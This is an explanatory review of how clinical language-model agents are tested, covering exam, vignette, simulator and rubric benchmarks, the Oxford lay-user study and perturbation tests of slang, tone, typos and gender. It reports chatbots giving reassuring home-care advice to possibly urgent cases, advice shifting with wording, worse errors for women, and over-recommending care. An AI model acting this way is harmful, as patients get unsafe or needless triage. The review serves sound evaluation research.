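# Robustness of clinical language-model agents to unclear patient language, and stress tests built from real patient interactions

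## What clinical agents are asked to do and how they are usually tested

A clinical agent is a language model that talks with a patient and gives advice or takes actions, such as recommending a level of care, looking up a record or booking a visit. Some patients use one through a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, others through an app run by a clinic or an insurer. The person who supplies the input and reads the output may have no medical training, whereas a clinician usually does both when a hospital uses a language model for internal work such as drafting notes.

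Many people already use chatbots this way. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, which found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, including questions about lab results and exercise plans as well as illness. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 500,000 conversations with Microsoft's chatbot, nearly one in five of which concerned the person's own symptoms or conditions.

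### One exchange, step by step

In an invented example, a 58-year-old man slips in his kitchen, hits his head, and types a message to a clinical agent a few hours later. The agent first has to turn his words into findings, in this case a blow to the head this morning and a mild headache now. It then has to notice what he left out and ask about it. From the findings it forms a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain them. Doctors weigh these conditions by danger as well as likelihood, so bleeding inside the skull stays on the list even though a bruise is far more probable.

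The agent then recommends a level of care, called the disposition, which can be anything from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care than it needs. Over-triage is usually less dangerous for the patient, but it makes them spend a day in a waiting room and takes up a place in the hospital's queue.

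Some agents then act by calling tools, which are functions such as a search for free appointments. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a test from Amazon's health AI group, gave agents 15 tools covering appointments, prescriptions, telehealth visits and the patient's profile. The paper describes two hypothetical agents that receive the same request and make equally correct tool calls. One books the appointment without asking how bad the symptoms are. The other assesses severity first, spots a risk from the patient's medicines and moves the patient to an urgent video visit. A test that checked only the tool calls would pass both agents. But a booking is itself a disposition, because giving a patient a slot next Thursday amounts to advising them to wait until then.

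How far an agent should go at each step is partly a matter of policy. Vatanparvar and colleagues distinguish three categories: general health education, which is safe for anyone; clinical judgment about a particular person, which needs professional oversight; and definitive diagnosis, which they would reserve for licensed clinicians. A reply to the man in the kitchen can hardly avoid the second category, because even "you can stay at home" is a judgment about him.

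### One invented case in three wordings

Written as a vignette (a short case, usually by a clinician, with the relevant facts selected and put in order), the invented case looks like this:

> A 58-year-old man slipped in his kitchen this morning and struck the back of his head. He did not lose consciousness and has not vomited. He has a mild headache. He takes apixaban for atrial fibrillation.

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots, and apixaban is a drug that reduces clotting. The correct answer in this case depends on the apixaban, because it raises the chance that a small bleed inside the skull will keep growing, and a mild headache in the first hours does not rule that out. The reference answer, which a grader treats as correct, is to go to the emergency department today.

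The same man might type:

> slipped in the kitchen this mornin n whacked the back of my head. didnt black out, havent been sick, bit of a headache thats all. im 58, on apixiban for afib. wife is doing my head in about it lol

Or he might type:

> whacked my head this mornin n got a bit of a headache. im 58, didnt black out, havent been sick. ok to just take something n sleep it off?

Both messages are untidy, through a mix of three different properties: noise, colloquial wording and ambiguity. Noise is anything that leaves the medical facts unchanged, such as the misspelt drug name, the missing apostrophes and the mention of the wife. Colloquial wording is everyday language in place of clinical terms, such as "black out" for losing consciousness. It counts as noise as long as each phrase has one medical meaning, but it is harder for a model to handle than a typo because the model has to translate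 it. For example, "doing my head in" is a British way of saying that someone is being annoying, and a model that read it as a symptom would add a false finding to the case. A message is ambiguous when it supports more than one clinical reading or leaves unclear what the patient wants.

Colloquial wording can also be ambiguous. If the man had written that he was "on thinners", a careful reader would want to know which drug he meant, since people use the phrase for both aspirin and apixaban. "Dizzy" can mean that the room seems to spin or that the person feels about to faint.

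Test designers do not always separate the three. Mama, Sheri and colleagues (2025), in *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight*, had a language model write 3,600 sets of patient descriptions, each with a noise-free, a medium-noise and a heavy-noise version. In their sample case, the medium version rambles about a childhood sunburn but still mentions the sore skin and the dents in the nails, so it is noise in the strict sense. But their scale also includes vague terms, incomplete descriptions and partly incorrect language, and they required only that each text remain clinically plausible, not that every fact survive. If a model's accuracy falls along such a scale, the model may be at fault for misreading the text, or the text may no longer support the diagnosis on file.

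In the kitchen example, the vignette and the slangy message describe the same patient, so a robust agent should give both the same answer, and if its answers differ, at least one is wrong. The last message fits at least two patients. One takes no relevant medicine and can reasonably rest at home, with someone watching for drowsiness, confusion or vomiting. The other takes apixaban and needs the hospital. No single disposition is right for both, however well the agent understands the message, but it can tell them apart by asking whether he takes anything that affects clotting. It also needs to clarify his request, because "take something" might mean paracetamol or ibuprofen, and ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk for someone on apixaban.

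This changes what a grader should look for. If a tester grades replies to the vague message against the reference answer, the emergency department, an agent that sends every patient with a bumped head to hospital passes, and one that asks about blood thinners fails. But asking isn't always right. If the agent asked the man who wrote the slangy message the same question, it would show that the agent had missed what he said. Since people do abandon chats, a good reply to the vague message may have to both ask the question and tell the patient to go to hospital now if the answer is yes.

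An agent with access to the man's medical records might find the apixaban without asking him. OpenAI's chatbot can use connected medical records if the user allows it, but the company warns that they may still list a medication the patient has stopped taking. For this man, it would be more dangerous if a new prescription had not yet been added to the record.

### Four kinds of test

The oldest method is the exam question. MedQA, the best-known set, consists of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and models are scored on the share they answer correctly. Grading is easy and undisputed. Vatanparvar and colleagues note that language models have approached or passed expert scores on such questions, but that published questions may have been in the models' training data. An exam question about the man in the kitchen would give the vignette and list five possible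 next steps. The list makes the task easier by showing the model which options are worth considering.

Vignette tests don't give the model a list of answers to choose from. The model reads the case and states a diagnosis or a disposition in its own words, which the tester compares with the reference answer. The great advantage of these tests is that a tester can delete only the apixaban and see whether the advice changes. Their weakness is that a clinician has already selected the relevant details. The man himself may not know that apixaban matters, but the clinician included it because it does, and a model can treat the mere presence of a drug in a four-sentence case as a hint.

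A patient simulator is a language model told to play a patient, so that the agent under test has to hold a conversation. Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues (2026), in *MEDPI*, trace the idea to medical schools, where students interview trained actors called standardised patients, and to the Objective Structured Clinical Examination, in which examiners watch such interviews and score them on a checklist. Using a model instead of an actor is faster. According to Harvard Medical School, whose researchers developed the simulator test CRAFT-MD with colleagues at Stanford, the test got through 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 15 hours of expert review, whereas people would have needed some 500 hours just to play the patients. A simulator test can show whether the agent asks about blood thinners at all, which an exam question cannot. However, the simulated patient has to behave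 like a real one, and Fajardo and colleagues criticise earlier simulators for being too cooperative or revealing key facts too soon. If a simulated patient mentions his blood thinner before the agent can ask, the test no longer shows whether the agent would have asked.

In the last kind of test, the model reads a conversation and writes the next reply, and a grader marks that reply against a rubric, a list of things a good reply should or should not contain. The standard example is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *Medmarks* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that the grader is GPT-4.1. A language model used as a grader is called a model judge.

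*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the arithmetic. Each criterion $j$ carries a weight $w_j$ between −10 and 10, never zero, and the judge decides whether the reply meets it ($z_j = 1$) or not ($z_j = 0$). The score for one conversation is

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j z_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

so a reply that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1, and a bad enough reply can score below zero. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, cut off at 0 and 1.

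An invented rubric for the vague message might give 8 points for asking about blood thinners, 6 for listing the warning signs of a bleed, 3 for plain language, and −7 for suggesting ibuprofen. Under the formula, a reply that lists the warning signs plainly, never asks about blood thinners and does not mention ibuprofen gets 9 of 17 possible points, or 53%, even though it misses the one question that decides the case. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory because points gained in one place make up for points lost in another.

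Even so, rubrics suit ambiguous messages better than a single reference answer does, because a physician can include "asks about blood thinners" as a criterion. They cannot test what the agent does with the patient's answer, since the conversation stops at the agent's reply. Rubrics are also expensive to extend. Vatanparvar and colleagues report that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria carry over from one case to another, so a tester who adds new cases must pay physicians to write most of the rubric.

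### Ecological validity

In psychology, ecological validity is the degree to which test conditions resemble conditions of use. To assess it for a clinical agent, it helps to ask who chose the facts in the message, who chose the words, whether the agent can request more information, and whether anyone has to understand the reply and act on it.

The usual tests are weak on the first two. Clinicians write the vignettes, and language models play the simulated patients. According to *Medmarks*, most HealthBench conversations are also synthetic, generated by a language model from situations that physicians had listed. The rest come from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from a collection of common search queries. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, write that the evidence on the safety of chatbots' health advice rests almost entirely on clinicians'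 vignettes, synthetic prompts and simulated users.

Real messages contain what those tests tend to leave out. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots and found incomplete context, emotional behaviour, and leading questions that can draw a model into agreeing with the user. "It's just a bump, right?" would be an example of a leading question.

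A test with low ecological validity can still be worth running. The vignette with the apixaban deleted is nothing like a real consultation, but it isolates a cause, which a collection of real chats cannot do. However, its score is an unreliable forecast of how the agent will do with patients. The score could be too high because a tidy case supplies facts that a patient might never mention, or too low because a format that requires an immediate answer penalises a model that would have asked a sensible question first. Finding out which effect is larger requires comparing results on tidy cases with results from real users, as researchers at Oxford did when they had members of the public consult chatbots about prepared cases.

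## Measuring the gap between clean cases and real users

Testers can check whether clean cases give a misleading picture of an agent's performance by giving the same cases to the agent directly and to people who then consult the agent about them. Bean, Payne and colleagues ran this comparison with 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and published it in Nature Medicine in February 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

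### The Oxford experiment

Three doctors wrote ten cases that could come up at home, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). They revised each case until all three agreed on the best of five dispositions: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and their pooled lists became the reference answer for diagnosis. The cases also contained medically irrelevant details, such as the patient's university course, so participants had to decide what was worth mentioning.

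The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each person worked through up to two cases, and each group produced 600 responses. Participants chose a service and named all the conditions that had influenced their choice. To be scored as correct, the service had to match the doctors' answer exactly, but the conditions needed only one match with the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized.

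The researchers also gave each model the full text of every case 60 times, with the same two questions. On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of responses and picked the right disposition in 56.3%. People who used those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group did about as well as the chatbot users on disposition and better on conditions. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the control group's success rate was more than 40%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. Yet the GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends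 or family for medical purposes, so a tester who relied on a satisfaction survey would have missed the problem.

### Two separate losses

The 34.5% figure is based on what participants wrote down at the end, not on what the models told them. When Bean and colleagues searched the conversations, they found that the models had mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of them. Readers nevertheless often take 94.9% and 34.5% as the model's accuracy before and after it meets the public. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, describes the whole fall as a loss of diagnostic accuracy and attributes it largely to incomplete or misreported information from laypeople.

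| Model | Relevant condition named, given the full case | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 29.0 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 32.2 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 17.6 |
| Average | 94.9% | 68.6% | 26.3 |

The total fall therefore splits into two parts:

$$94.9 - 34.5 = \underbrace{(94.9 - 68.6)}_{\text{conversation loss: } 26.3} + \underbrace{(68.6 - 34.5)}_{\text{uptake loss: } 34.1}$$

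Conversation loss comes from what the model was told and how it interpreted it. Uptake loss comes from what people did with the advice, and it was at least 34.1 points, because the 34.5% figure is an upper bound. If the man who hit his head in the kitchen never mentions his apixaban and the agent tells him he has a bruise, the failure is conversation loss. If the agent warns him about a bleed in its fourth paragraph, but he stops reading after the second, it is uptake loss. Making an agent better at understanding slang, typos and incomplete stories can reduce only conversation loss, which was the smaller of the two here.

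Participants seem to have had little idea which of the models' suggestions to trust. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. At most about half of the relevant suggestions can have reached a final answer (34.5 divided by 68.6), and the true share is lower if some participants relied on their own knowledge. Two participants' explanations of their choices suggest that they treated the chatbot like a person, with one remarking that it "seemed pretty confident".

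The models' ranking also changed, with Command R+ scoring lowest on the full cases and highest in conversation. This is weak evidence that Command R+ was better in conversation, because the margins of error there were about six points either way and the ranges overlap. Still, anyone choosing among the three by vignette score would have picked Llama 3, whose lead over GPT-4o nearly disappeared when people were involved.

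Some of the conversation loss may come from the kind of question asked rather than from missing or misread facts. The direct prompt asked for all relevant conditions, whereas several participants mainly asked closed questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. Closed questions invite narrow answers, but the scoring favours long lists because a single match is enough. The researchers added the model-only runs after registering their study plan, to make sense of the human results, so the split is better treated as exploratory than as a confirmed estimate.

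The published figures do not allow the same split for disposition. The models got 44% of dispositions wrong even when given the whole case, and accuracy fell only about 12 points further when people were involved. That fall was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Bean and colleagues extracted the conditions that the models mentioned in conversation, but did not report which level of care the models recommended. The chatbots may have given poor triage advice, or people may have ignored good advice. The conversations are public, so someone could still check this.

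### What went wrong in the conversations

To see how information went missing, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of what the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, though the paper does not report whether these additions always supplied everything that was missing. In the other 9 of the 30 conversations, the participant never supplied the missing information. Because the sample is so small, the true share of such conversations could plausibly be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

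The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant with the gallstones case who told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. A patient may not know that the location of a pain matters, which is why doctors ask about it. Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, says in the article that the burden of writing the perfect question should not fall on users.

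The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one, "Saudi Arabia" in the other) and expanded on it. One model recommended a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Participants sometimes caught such errors. In a kidney-stone case, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant guided it to a correct conclusion.

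The best-known example is a pair of messages about the subarachnoid haemorrhage case, both sent to GPT-4o. One participant described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark room with over-the-counter painkillers. The other participant also reported a stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised going to the emergency room.

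The two messages differ in their facts as well as their wording, so the pair does not show that wording alone changed the advice. The Star quoted Bean as saying of the pair that "very, very small words make very big differences". Only the second message says that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. The second participant also described a worse headache and asked outright what to do. To isolate the effect of wording, a tester would have to keep the onset and severity the same in both messages. The reply to the first message was still dangerous, because a bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency. GPT-4o could have asked how the headache started.

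### Whether exam scores would have predicted it

Bean and colleagues then checked whether scores on a standard benchmark would have predicted the problem. They scored each model on the 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to their ten cases, then compared its score for each case with that of the participants who had used the same model. Across the three models and ten cases, the exam score was higher than the participants' score for naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their score for disposition in 26.

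The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the human results, so they were little help in predicting which cases would go badly, and a tester could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the matched questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer.

The comparison is rougher than it looks, though. Only 6 of the questions matched the tinnitus case and 10 the haemorrhage case, so a single question could move those scores by 10 points or more, and noise of that size would hide a weak correlation. The filter also selected questions that mentioned a condition, which need not test whether a model can recognise it from symptoms, let alone choose between a GP and an ambulance. It would be fair to conclude that MedQA is a poor forecast of how people will fare with a model, but not that medical knowledge is irrelevant to it.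 (Simulated patients, which the researchers also tried, predicted the human results poorly as well.)

### How far the result carries over to patients

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out a written case, not to describe an illness of their own. Ethan Goh of Stanford University pointed out, in a New York Times article reprinted by The Star, that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. It is unclear which way this biases the result. Someone in real pain has more reason to give a full account and read the whole reply, and knows things that no case description includes, but may also be frightened or exhausted and does not have the relevant symptoms written out in front of them.

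The doctors had chosen conditions whose symptoms they could describe without specialist terms, and participants could borrow their phrasing. The participants' messages were therefore probably tidier than those of patients who have to find their own words. The experiment measures what happens when people relay a clean case, so it captures only part of the difficulty of real patient language. Bean and colleagues add that results might differ for rare conditions or unusual presentations, since their cases were common and participants might already recognise them.

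The tested models are also old. An OpenAI spokesperson said in the same article that the company had phased out the tested model, and that its current models are significantly better at health questions and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions should reduce conversation loss, but they may not reduce uptake loss. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users.

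### Evidence from newer models

No repeat of the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The closest match is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's registered trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 adults, who each read one of 48 short cases and gave a diagnosis and a level of care unaided, then answered again after using either a DeepSeek model (v3 or r1) or a search engine. The university completed the trial in July 2025, but no results appear to have been published.

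Its design improves on the Oxford one because everyone answers before and after using the tool, so the researchers can see whether it changed a right answer to a wrong one. But it excludes people who answered "don't know", as well as anyone who finished in under six minutes in the chatbot group or under three minutes in the search group. A test like this should include hasty and confused users, and the unequal cut-offs could bias the comparison between the groups.

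In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the problem, how models respond to a vague first message. In July 2026 they sent scripted openings such as "leg sore maybe pulled it" to OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without special instructions, the models gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions in 9 of 12 runs. In 8 of the 12, the first reply also contained three or more questions relevant to urgency. So newer models do ask questions, as OpenAI says, but they often give reassuring advice in the same message.

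One opening message mentioned vomiting and possible food poisoning. All three models replied with home care advice and lists of warning signs, and none asked about chronic illness or regular medicines. The scripted patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. When the opening message was "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warnings and asked questions. The models seem to have been more careful when the message sounded alarming, which does little to help patients who do not realise that anything is seriously wrong. The evidence is thin, with four cases, one run per model and no human users, but it suggests that one cause of conversation loss persists in models newer than those of 2024.

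Unlike both of those studies, Breda and colleagues studied people describing their own symptoms. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 users each talked to one of five versions of an agent built on Google's Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four sought more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among users who later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. A list counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its top five suggestions.

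The agent's odds of listing the right diagnosis were 2.56 times those of clinicians who read the same conversations. This suggests that missing information limited accuracy more than misreading did, although the clinicians could not ask their own questions. The study does not measure uptake loss because it scores the agent's list, not what users concluded from it. The user-led version also ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, and the reference diagnoses were users' own reports of what a clinician had told them.

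*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reanalyses some of the Oxford conversations. Two raters scored 12 of the longest ones with an instrument designed for judging doctors' communication. They sometimes disagreed about what had happened. When a model failed to respond, for example, one rater saw a technical fault and the other saw hostile behaviour. Testers who plan to explain uptake loss by rating the agent's manner should expect to spend time first agreeing on how to score such cases.

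### Running the comparison on another agent

Recruiting participants for such a test need not be expensive. The Oxford study paid its 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, excluding platform fees and the doctors' time. With 200 conversations, a success rate near 69% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect losses as large as those in the Oxford study, but not to rank similar agents. Results from a few cases also may not hold for others.

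A tester should record what the agent recommended in each conversation as well as what the participant decided, for disposition and not only for diagnosis. One further step, which Bean and colleagues did not report taking, would divide the conversation loss itself. A clinician writes out in tidy prose only the facts that the participant supplied, and the tester gives this summary to the agent. If $V$ is the agent's accuracy on the full case, $S$ its accuracy on the summaries, $C$ its accuracy in conversation and $U$ the accuracy of participants' final answers, then

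$$V - U = (V - S) + (S - C) + (C - U)$$

Here $V - S$ is the loss from facts that never reached the agent, because the participant left them out or the agent failed to ask. $S - C$ is the loss from how the facts arrived, including the participant's wording, their order and any closed questions. $C - U$ is the uptake loss. The agent has to answer the same question with the same maximum number of suggestions each time, or the differences will partly reflect the format.

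These figures don't measure whether people are better off with the agent than without it, so a study still needs a control group. In the Oxford study, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in more than two thirds of conversations, but the people who used them were worse at naming one than people who used a search engine.

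## Testing whether wording alone changes the answer

The loss $S - C$ in the last formula combines several effects, including that of wording. A perturbation test isolates the effect of wording. The tester rewords a case without changing its facts and checks whether the model's answer changes. The test needs no participants, so a small team can run it on thousands of cases and repeat it whenever the model changes.

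### How to run a perturbation test

The tester needs both urgent and harmless cases with settled reference answers. If every case is an emergency, an agent that becomes more cautious whenever it reads slang will look robust. Cases near the line between two dispositions are the most informative, because even a model that is very sensitive to wording will probably send a man with crushing chest pain to hospital. The tester must also exclude cases where the feature being changed is medically relevant. For example, a test that swaps the patient's gender cannot use cases about pregnancy or prostate cancer.

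Each rewrite of a patient's message should change only one thing. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, Zhao and Yang (2026) test everyday wording, which leaves the content unchanged, separately from messages that contain a false health claim. A short program can add typos or stray spaces without changing anything else. Adding slang, worry or hedging takes a writer, usually another language model, which may change more than the tester asked for. Testers can check for this by having the same model also paraphrase each case in neutral prose, with the same settings and at about the same length. If the answers change as often for the neutral paraphrase as for the slangy version, slang is not the cause.

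For the audit, someone lists every fact in the original and looks for each one in the rewrite, then lists anything the rewrite adds. A rewrite can easily lose a fact. In the slangy version of his message, the man who hit his head in the kitchen writes that he hasn't "been sick". A British reader will understand that he has not vomited, but an American may understand only that he has not been ill. For an agent with American patients, the rewrite has lost one of the findings used to judge how urgent a head injury is.

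Some testers automate the audit by scoring how similar two texts are. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that such scores can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as close matches. They instead used models trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and kept a rewrite only if it followed from the original and the original followed from it. Of 2,000 machine-written rewrites of 200 exam questions, 1,776 passed. Two model judges and a clinician then reviewed those and kept 1,761. The filter therefore passed few faulty rewrites, but the clinician never saw the 224 it rejected. If it rejects colloquial language more often than formal language, the remaining test is easier than it should be.

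The model then gets both versions with the same instructions. Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can receive different advice twice in a row. The tester therefore also runs the original twice and subtracts that background rate:

$$\text{excess change} = P(\text{original and rewrite get different answers}) - P(\text{two runs of the original get different answers})$$

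Finally, the tester compares each case with its own rewrite. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the counts might be:

| | Slangy version right | Slangy version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean version right | 580 | 160 |
| Clean version wrong | 60 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 74% to 64%. McNemar's test, the standard one for such pairs, ignores the 780 cases that the model got right twice or wrong twice. It asks whether the other 220 split evenly, as they roughly should if wording makes no difference on average:

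$$\chi^2 = \frac{(160 - 60)^2}{160 + 60} \approx 45.5$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this result is clear. With 100 cases in the same proportions, the split would be 16 to 6, which is borderline. About 200 cases would usually be enough to detect a drop of this size. The table also shows that the 10-point drop in accuracy understates the effect of wording, because 22% of the patients got a right answer with one wording and a wrong answer with the other.

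### Effects on care advice

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an early test of this kind in *The Medium is the Message*. They used 61 synthetic cancer cases, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. They changed each message in nine ways. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender, two made the tone hedged or "colorful", and five were mechanical: typos, stray spaces, all capitals, all lower case, and exclamation marks in place of full stops. Four models, including GPT-4, replied in free text. A smaller model then extracted the answers to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a resource such as a test or a referral.

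For the question about managing at home, the main results were as follows, in percentage points above the rate for simply re-running the unchanged message:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards home care | Changed towards home care, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Hedged tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
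| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Average reported for all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* misreads the table when it describes the result as a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage. The advice changed about 7 points more often, counting changes in either direction. Changes towards home care rose by about 5 points, and wrong ones by about 4. Since some advice also moved the other way, the net rise in home-care advice was probably smaller than 5 points. Overall accuracy did not change, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed these shifts.

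The colorful tone had the largest effect. To produce it, the researchers asked a model to add exclamations such as "wow" and intensifiers such as "really", and their sample message begins "Oh god, I've developed a rash". The experiment therefore shows that models react to dramatic language, but it doesn't show how they handle slang that needs interpreting, such as "whacked my head". The hedged tone may change the meaning as well as the wording. A patient who writes "I think I've developed a rash" has arguably reported a less certain fact, so a change in advice could be partly reasonable.

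Gourabathina and colleagues also found worse results for women, although they had removed conditions tied to one sex. For most of the nine changes, the models were more likely to drop a recommended visit for a woman than for a man, and more likely to be wrong when they did. Several changes altered home-care advice more often for men, but the models wrongly told a greater proportion of women to stay at home. With stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for women. The gaps were similar when the researchers removed gender and grouped patients by the gender each model predicted. The most accurate model was right only 55% of the time, so something in the writing other than the patient's real gender may contribute to the gaps.

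The researchers repeated seven of the changes on 1,333 exam and skin-disease cases, both as vignettes and as simulated conversations, and diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points. The average drop was nearly the same for plain vignettes (7.5 points) and conversations with several turns (7.6 points), although the researchers describe the problem as amplified in conversation. In an appendix, they report a rerun at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness, and 24% of recommendations changed. That figure is hard to use because the appendix table also lists 24% for the unperturbed baseline, which the researchers treat as zero in the text.

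### Whether clinicians react to wording too

If doctors also changed their advice when a patient sounded dramatic, the tone might carry real medical information, and a model would be right to respond to it. To compare models with people, the MIT group turned 200 cases into 800 versions and gave them to four models and 36 medical students (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025, *The MedPerturb Dataset*). Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case. The students recommended home care more often than the models did, by about 37 percentage points. The researchers concluded that changes of gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

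The measure behind that conclusion is a weak one for this purpose. Mutual information captures how much the answer to the original case tells one about the answer to the reworded case. It is zero if the two are unrelated, but it is also zero if a model gives the same answer to everything, because there is then nothing to predict. Suppose a student says yes to home care in half the cases and changes the answer in 10% of them after rewording. The mutual information is

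$$\ln 2 - \left[-0.1\ln 0.1 - 0.9\ln 0.9\right] \approx 0.37$$

whereas a model that says no to every case in every wording scores 0 and looks less stable, although it never changed its mind. The models in this study almost always advised against home care, so their low scores may partly reflect that habit. The data are public, and a simple count of changed answers would settle the matter.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* reports that the students' recommendations for home care rose by more than 30% when they read a machine-written summary of a simulated consultation instead of the original vignette, while the models' advice hardly changed. The summary may have left out symptoms or made them seem less serious. A clinic whose staff check an agent's work by reading summaries should therefore test the summaries too.

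*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, compared five models with ten physicians, who had an average of 12 years' experience and provided 7,356 annotations. The reference answer was the majority view of three physicians on the original wording. GPT-4o scored 91.7% on the original cases, slightly above the physicians' 90.5%, but lost 10.1 points when the tone became colorful. Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, started with the lowest accuracy but never lost more than 3.6 points, so ranking the models by accuracy on the original cases would have put the steadiest one last.

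GPT-4o wrote the new versions and might have changed the facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. On these cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all four changes, and Qwen lost 13.0. On whether the patient needed a visit, DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 12.5 points. The physicians changed by only 0.8 points, but the comparison is biased in their favor because the researchers had selected cases on which physicians were stable. This filter works well against faulty rewrites, though a rewrite could still alter an important fact without changing the yes-or-no answer.

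In the 2025 experiment, the worrying changes were towards staying at home, whereas in *Sense and Sensitivity* most models recommended more unnecessary care than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. The two results are compatible because the earlier study counted changes from each model's own first answer, while the later one counted errors against physicians. The studies also used different models and answer formats, with free text in one and yes-or-no decisions in the other. Testers should count both kinds of error rather than assume that untidy language leads to under-triage.

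### Typos, sound-alikes and missing words

Mechanical errors seem to harm performance less than a change of voice does. *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications* (Joshi, 2026) tested typos, homophones (sound-alike words, such as "decease" for "disease") and deleted words, each at three levels of severity, with typos reaching 50% at the highest level. Performance improved or fell by less than 5% of its original value in 151 of 270 combinations of model, task, measure and type of error. It fell by more than half in only 15.

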